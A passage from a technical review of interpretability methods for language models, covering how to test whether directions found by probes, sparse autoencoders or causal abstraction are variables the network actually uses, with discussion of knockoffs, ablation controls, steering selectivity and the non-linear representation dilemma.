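But these arrows can't be direct effects in the model's computation. A transformer computes a layer's activation at one token from the previous layer's activations at that token and earlier ones. If the text is fixed, overwriting a feature at token 5 can't change any feature in the same layer at token 6. The model also doesn't compute one feature from another within a single activation. The dependence must come from the text or from earlier layers. To study the computation, one would have to relate features in different layers.

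The theorem also requires at least as many dimensions as features, but the main experiment used 3,072 features in a layer with 768 dimensions. The assumption therefore fails in the setting where researchers most want to use the method.

### Randomising an attribute of the prompt

MERLiN, which searches brain recordings for an effect of a known source, is another way to look for influences between features. To adapt it to a language model, let S be a randomised attribute of the prompt, such as whether a customer's message contains an angry sentence. Let C1 be the output of a probe for anger, with direction v, and let F be the activations. We would then look for a direction w whose signal, wᵀF, depends on C1 but is independent of S given C1. Such a signal might represent a plan to apologise.

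Randomisation is easier in a neural network than in a brain experiment, because the experimenter can choose S with a random number generator, independently of everything else in the prompt. The experimenter can also read the activations without measurement noise and collect many more samples. With 100,000 prompts, the margin of error for a partial correlation near zero would be about ±0.006, compared with roughly ±0.26 for a session of brain recordings. The experimenter could choose w on one set of prompts and test it on another.

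However, the rest of the prompt has to vary. A network usually computes the same activations every time it reads the same text. If the prompts differed only in S, every signal would take just two values. C1 would then reveal S exactly, and any signal that differed between the two prompts would meet both conditions.

C1 should also come from an earlier layer than the signal, since features in the same activation don't affect one another. This settles the causal order in advance. But the residual stream carries a copy of C1 into later layers, and since that copy meets both conditions, a search could return it instead of an effect of C1.

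MERLiN avoids C1 by searching perpendicular to v, which works only if the mixing is orthogonal. Under superposition the mixing can't be orthogonal, because there are more features than dimensions and their directions can't all be perpendicular. Interference from other features would also make the probe's output an imperfect measure of anger. Some of S's influence through anger would then appear to bypass C1, so a true effect could fail the second condition.

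A different inner product, which changes how angles between directions are measured, might help. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses one from earlier work by Park and colleagues that makes the directions of causally separable concepts nearly perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if intervening on one doesn't change the distribution of the other. This inner product could help distinguish unrelated concepts, but a cause and its effect are not causally separable.

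Alternatively, the search could use the writing direction of C1, which is the change in the activation when C1 alone increases. If w is perpendicular to that direction, C1 has no direct weight in wᵀF, whether or not the mixing is orthogonal. The corresponding column of an SAE's dictionary could be used to estimate the direction. The average difference between activations for angry and calm prompts would not work, because it also includes the effects of C1, so the search would remove the signal it was meant to find.

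Two other assumptions are doubtful. An angry sentence changes a prompt's length, vocabulary and topic as well as its tone, so S can influence later features without going through C1, which would hide some true effects. Matching the sentences carefully could reduce this problem but probably not eliminate it. C1 is also likely to have many effects, so the search would probably return a weighted sum of them instead of a single feature.

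Effects in a network may also be nonlinear. A feature might become active only when anger exceeds a threshold, and a partial correlation could miss much of that dependence. The nonlinear version of MERLiN could detect it, but the standard form of its dependence measure compares every pair of samples. With 100,000 prompts, each computation of the measure takes about five billion comparisons, so the analyst would need an approximation or a smaller sample.

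A network also allows a more direct experiment that is rarely possible in a brain. The experimenter can add a random amount of C1's writing direction to the activation, instead of randomising the prompt, and record how later layers change. The random amount is independent of the prompt, so any systematic change must result from the intervention, and no conditional independence test is needed. The prompt-based search could still help the experimenter choose which directions to test.

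## Testing whether a recovered direction is a causal variable

Only an intervention can show that a network uses a direction. But an analyst may start with thousands of candidates, so it makes sense to first run quicker tests that can eliminate many of them or show that the extraction method doesn't work.

### Planted variables

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers test extraction methods on data in which they have planted the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) did this in the experiments with random directions described earlier, where most types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructed the data fairly well but missed most of the planted features. A method that fails on such simple data probably can't be trusted on real activations, but success shows only that the method works when the data have the planted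 structure.

Even perfect recovery shows only a geometric match, so *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) adds an intervention to the planted-feature test. It takes inputs with one active feature, sets the matching SAE entry to zero, and divides the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means the intervention changed the target output about as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

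Researchers usually match recovered directions to true features by absolute cosine similarity, which ignores sign. In one toy model from the same work, the best match pointed the opposite way from the true feature. Turning it "on" pushed the output below zero, where the network clips it, so the measured effect was exactly zero. An analyst who didn't check the sign would have wrongly concluded that the direction had no effect.

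### Agreement between runs and samples

The next step is to repeat the extraction with other random seeds and other samples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fits a direction for one behaviour separately on two halves of the data. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for a random control, but about a third of each direction's squared length is orthogonal to the other.

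Resampling should keep grouped data together. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses five conversations for each question and resamples whole questions rather than individual conversations. If all five conversations about each question had the same outcome, treating them as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

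As with repeated SAE runs, agreement makes a direction reproducible but not necessarily correct.

### Random directions and random networks

A direction's score is hard to interpret without knowing what score a meaningless direction would get. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input, such as which word is present. A feature can therefore have a clear label without reflecting anything the network has learned.

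The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on real activations also did about as well as fully trained SAEs on tests other than interpretability. They scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. The editing result is more worrying because it shows that even a test with an intervention can fail to distinguish learned features from partly random ones.

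Probes need a similar control. Hewitt and Liang, cited in Joshi and colleagues' paper on interpretability claims, found that probes can achieve high accuracy even on randomly assigned labels. The relevant measure is therefore how much more accurate a probe is on the real labels than on random ones.

### Controlling false discoveries

Testing thousands of features against a label will produce false positives by chance. At the 5% level, 32,000 unrelated features would give about 1,600. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies an existing statistical method, knockoffs, to this problem. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but tell us nothing about the label that the originals don't. The procedure is as follows:

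1. Generate a knockoff for every feature.
2. Fit one regression that predicts the label from all the features and knockoffs, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients.
3. For each feature, compute W, the absolute coefficient of the feature minus that of its knockoff.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) is at most q.
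5. Select the features with W ≥ t.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction once the others are known, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. Under the method's assumptions, the expected share of false discoveries is at most q.

Enkhbayar applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. The test included only the 512 most active features, because the method needs more samples than features. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the procedure selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

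The average W of the selected features was 5.40 times the average absolute W of the rest. Enkhbayar treats this as strong separation, but selecting the largest values always creates some separation, and selecting the top quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2.

The guarantee also requires knockoffs that follow the features' true distribution, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution. One of the top three features was active on only 5.2% of inputs and zero on the others, while a normally distributed copy would almost never be exactly zero. The feature and its knockoff are therefore not interchangeable, and the true share of false discoveries could exceed 10%. The analysis used a single random seed, and the reported 77.4% accuracy in predicting sentiment was measured on the same sentences used to fit the regression.

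Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no signal relevant to the task. This doesn't follow, because the test can miss weak features, and two features with the same information can make each other look unnecessary. More importantly for causal claims, a selected feature helps to predict the label, which is a human judgement about the review, but the network may not use that feature.

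### Removing a direction

To test for use, an experimenter can remove the direction from the activation h. If v is the direction scaled to length one, the new activation is

h − (v·h)v.

*A Capitulation Direction* does this at three points in every layer, so that the model can't write the direction back later.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing the fitted direction reduced the number of "derailed" answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed answers. It also changed the text of 42 and 44 of the answers, so the control disturbed the model but had little effect on derailment.

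*A Capitulation Direction* uses a stricter control than a random direction. It tests a direction that the same procedure produced but that failed validation. A random direction may barely overlap with anything important in the model, whereas a rejected one probably lies where activations vary a lot. If removing the rejected direction also changed behaviour, the intervention would probably be causing general damage to the model.

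A probe's direction may affect a model's behaviour for reasons that can't be seen from its geometry. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removes a probe's truth direction from one layer, which changes the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with that direction changes the behaviour on only 6.8%. The figure rises to 12.1% when the 16 features are chosen both for alignment with the probe and for influence on the output, as measured by gradients. For random features, it is 0.7%.

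### A direction the network doesn't use

A recovered direction can track a property of the world without affecting a given output of the model. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives a clear example. One of the model's output heads predicts which way a neutrino was travelling. SAE features reliably track physical properties of the event, including how bright and clean it is, but removing these features or imposing them on events that lack them does not change the head's prediction.

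This can happen whenever an output doesn't depend on part of the activation. Suppose an activation has two entries, h1 and h2, where h2 encodes brightness and the head uses only h1. A probe can read brightness perfectly from h2, but changing h2 cannot affect the head's prediction. Another head, such as one that estimates uncertainty, might still use h2. A claim that a network does or doesn't use a feature should therefore refer to a specific output.

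### Steering one concept and watching the others

A direction may also affect more than the intended concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on 382,884 sentences generated from a grammar. Each sentence had a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could vary the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations that these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, without changing the language models.

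Some correlational scores were high. Most features responded to only one concept, and simple probes could recover every concept from the features. But each concept was spread over many features, and probes needed at least ten of them before their accuracy levelled off. This helps explain why the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each concept to a single feature, was well below 1. Most methods, including probes trained with labels, did worse when the correlation between two concepts exceeded 0.5.

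Mueller and colleagues then steered one feature at a time:

1. For each concept value, choose the feature with the largest estimated effect on a probe of the model's final layer.
2. Set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data.
3. Use final-layer probes to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value.
4. Divide the effect on the intended value by the sum of the effects on the values of other concepts. This ratio is the feature's selectivity.

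When the correlation in the training sentences was only 0.1, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 for the three kinds of SAE in both models. The combined side effects were therefore typically three or four times as large as the intended effect, though spread over several concept values. Mueller and colleagues found the same problem in SAEs trained on uniformly distributed concepts, so correlated training data can't be the only cause. A few features were much more selective, with ratios around 1. The researchers conclude that correlational scores don't show that concepts can be steered independently.

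Steering two features together had nearly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of 0.93 to 1.00. This makes side effects predictable. The researchers also interpret it as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces, but additivity alone doesn't show this, because even two identical directions would have additive effects if the later layers responded linearly.

Side effects don't prove that a recovered direction is wrong, either. The concepts may have been unrelated in the SAE's training sentences but related in the language model's training text. If the model uses sentiment to compute domain, a perfect intervention on sentiment should change both. The steering was also strong enough to push activations outside their normal range, which could itself cause side effects. A selectivity test shows whether steering a feature changes only one concept, but a causal variable can affect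 many.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about how several variables work together. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it to define when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. One map, τ, translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and another, ω, translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

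τ(network's state after intervention i) = algorithm's state after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that the maps cover.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm sets B1 to 1 if the left pair matches and to 0 otherwise, does the same with B2 for the right pair, and answers yes if B1 = B2. To test whether a network works this way, researchers swap parts of its activations between inputs:

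1. Run the network on a base input, such as two stars on the left and a circle and a square on the right. Here B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input whose left pair doesn't match, so that B1 = 0.
3. Copy the part of the activation that supposedly represents B1 from the source run into the base run, and continue the computation.
4. In the algorithm, B1 and B2 are now both 0, so the answer should be yes. Check whether the network gives the same answer.

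*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after such a swap.

Choosing which part of the activation to copy is difficult. Geiger and colleagues report that no set of individual neurons worked for a network trained on this task, but that copying coordinates worked once the activation was rotated. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation. It swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, rotates the result back, and adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's.

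### Arbitrary maps can match almost anything

A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, provided that

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
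- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the activation identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute any value that an algorithm would compute from that input and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map only has to send the altered coordinates to some activation that produces the required answer. The map can therefore perform the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

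The researchers also trained such maps in an experiment with sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model must complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The fully trained 410-million-parameter model could do the task, but it began to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout the model's training, while the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

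In a small network trained on the matching task, linear maps fitted the algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Nonlinear maps fitted it well in every layer, so unlike linear maps, they could not show where the network represents the variables. Much of the evidence in such tests therefore comes from requiring the map to be linear.

### Replies and restrictions

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements any computation if "implements" is defined loosely enough. Geiger and colleagues think a complicated map can count as implementation in a minimal sense, because it still shows how to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But a good explanation should also help predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further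 training, and most of these maps are unlikely to do so.

They add that Sutter and colleagues struggled to learn the maps in practice, but this is true of only one of the three algorithms for the matching task. That algorithm required copying the first object, and its results stayed near 50%. Nonlinear maps did very well for the other two.

Testing on new inputs is a useful restriction, but the inputs have to be new in a relevant way. The learned maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing. A map that fails with new names has probably learned something about the training names rather than a general variable for name order.

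Another option is to limit the map. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. Such limits exclude curved features that a network may use, and they don't guarantee a unique answer. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the solution. Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights gives a baseline for how much the map learns by itself.

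One can also require each variable to be represented in its own part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't determine where a variable is represented. It therefore assigns each concept to a separate block of coordinates, so that intervening on the block corresponds to intervening on the concept.

Geiger and colleagues also give three criteria for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. In the matching task, suppose the network wrongly answers yes when there are two matching stars on the left and a circle and a square on the right. The error would make sense if the part that represents B2 had the value for a match. A probe trained only on correct answers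 can't show whether a direction follows the true state of the input or the value the network computed, so errors are a useful test.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims into Judea Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The table applies these levels to a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
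|---|---|---|
| Association: refusal can be predicted from this layer | A probe that works on new prompts | Whether the model uses the information |
| Intervention: changing this direction changes how often the model refuses | Experiments that change the direction over a set of prompts | Whether other mechanisms exist, and whether the effect holds for other prompts |
| Counterfactual: the model would have refused this particular prompt if the activation had been different | The same run with only that change, and everything else fixed | What would happen with any other prompt |

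Steering can therefore show that a direction controls refusal, but not that it is the model's refusal variable. The direction might combine several concepts or work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking whether the effect transfers to other kinds of text, is specific, and combines with other interventions as a causal model would predict. They also note that an identifiability proof doesn't replace these experiments, since a method could uniquely recover a feature that the model never uses.

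They argue that most counterfactual claims are hard to verify because they require a structural model of what stays fixed. This seems too strict for changes to raw activations. A network's equations are known, so an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and one altered activation. Claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had judged the request harmless, are harder to verify. Many activations could correspond to that judgement, and they might lead to different answers.

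Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often claims go beyond the evidence. Language models did most of the classification, and people checked 12 of the papers. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supported. A common example was describing an intervention result as "the circuit" for a behaviour, which implies it is the only one. The gap was two levels in 12.4% of cases, as when a paper used only a probe but said that the model "encodes" a property.

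These figures measure wording, not whether the findings are correct. The classification ignored hedges such as "may encode", and some researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the property. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose gap came only from such conventional phrases, the share fell to 47.0%.
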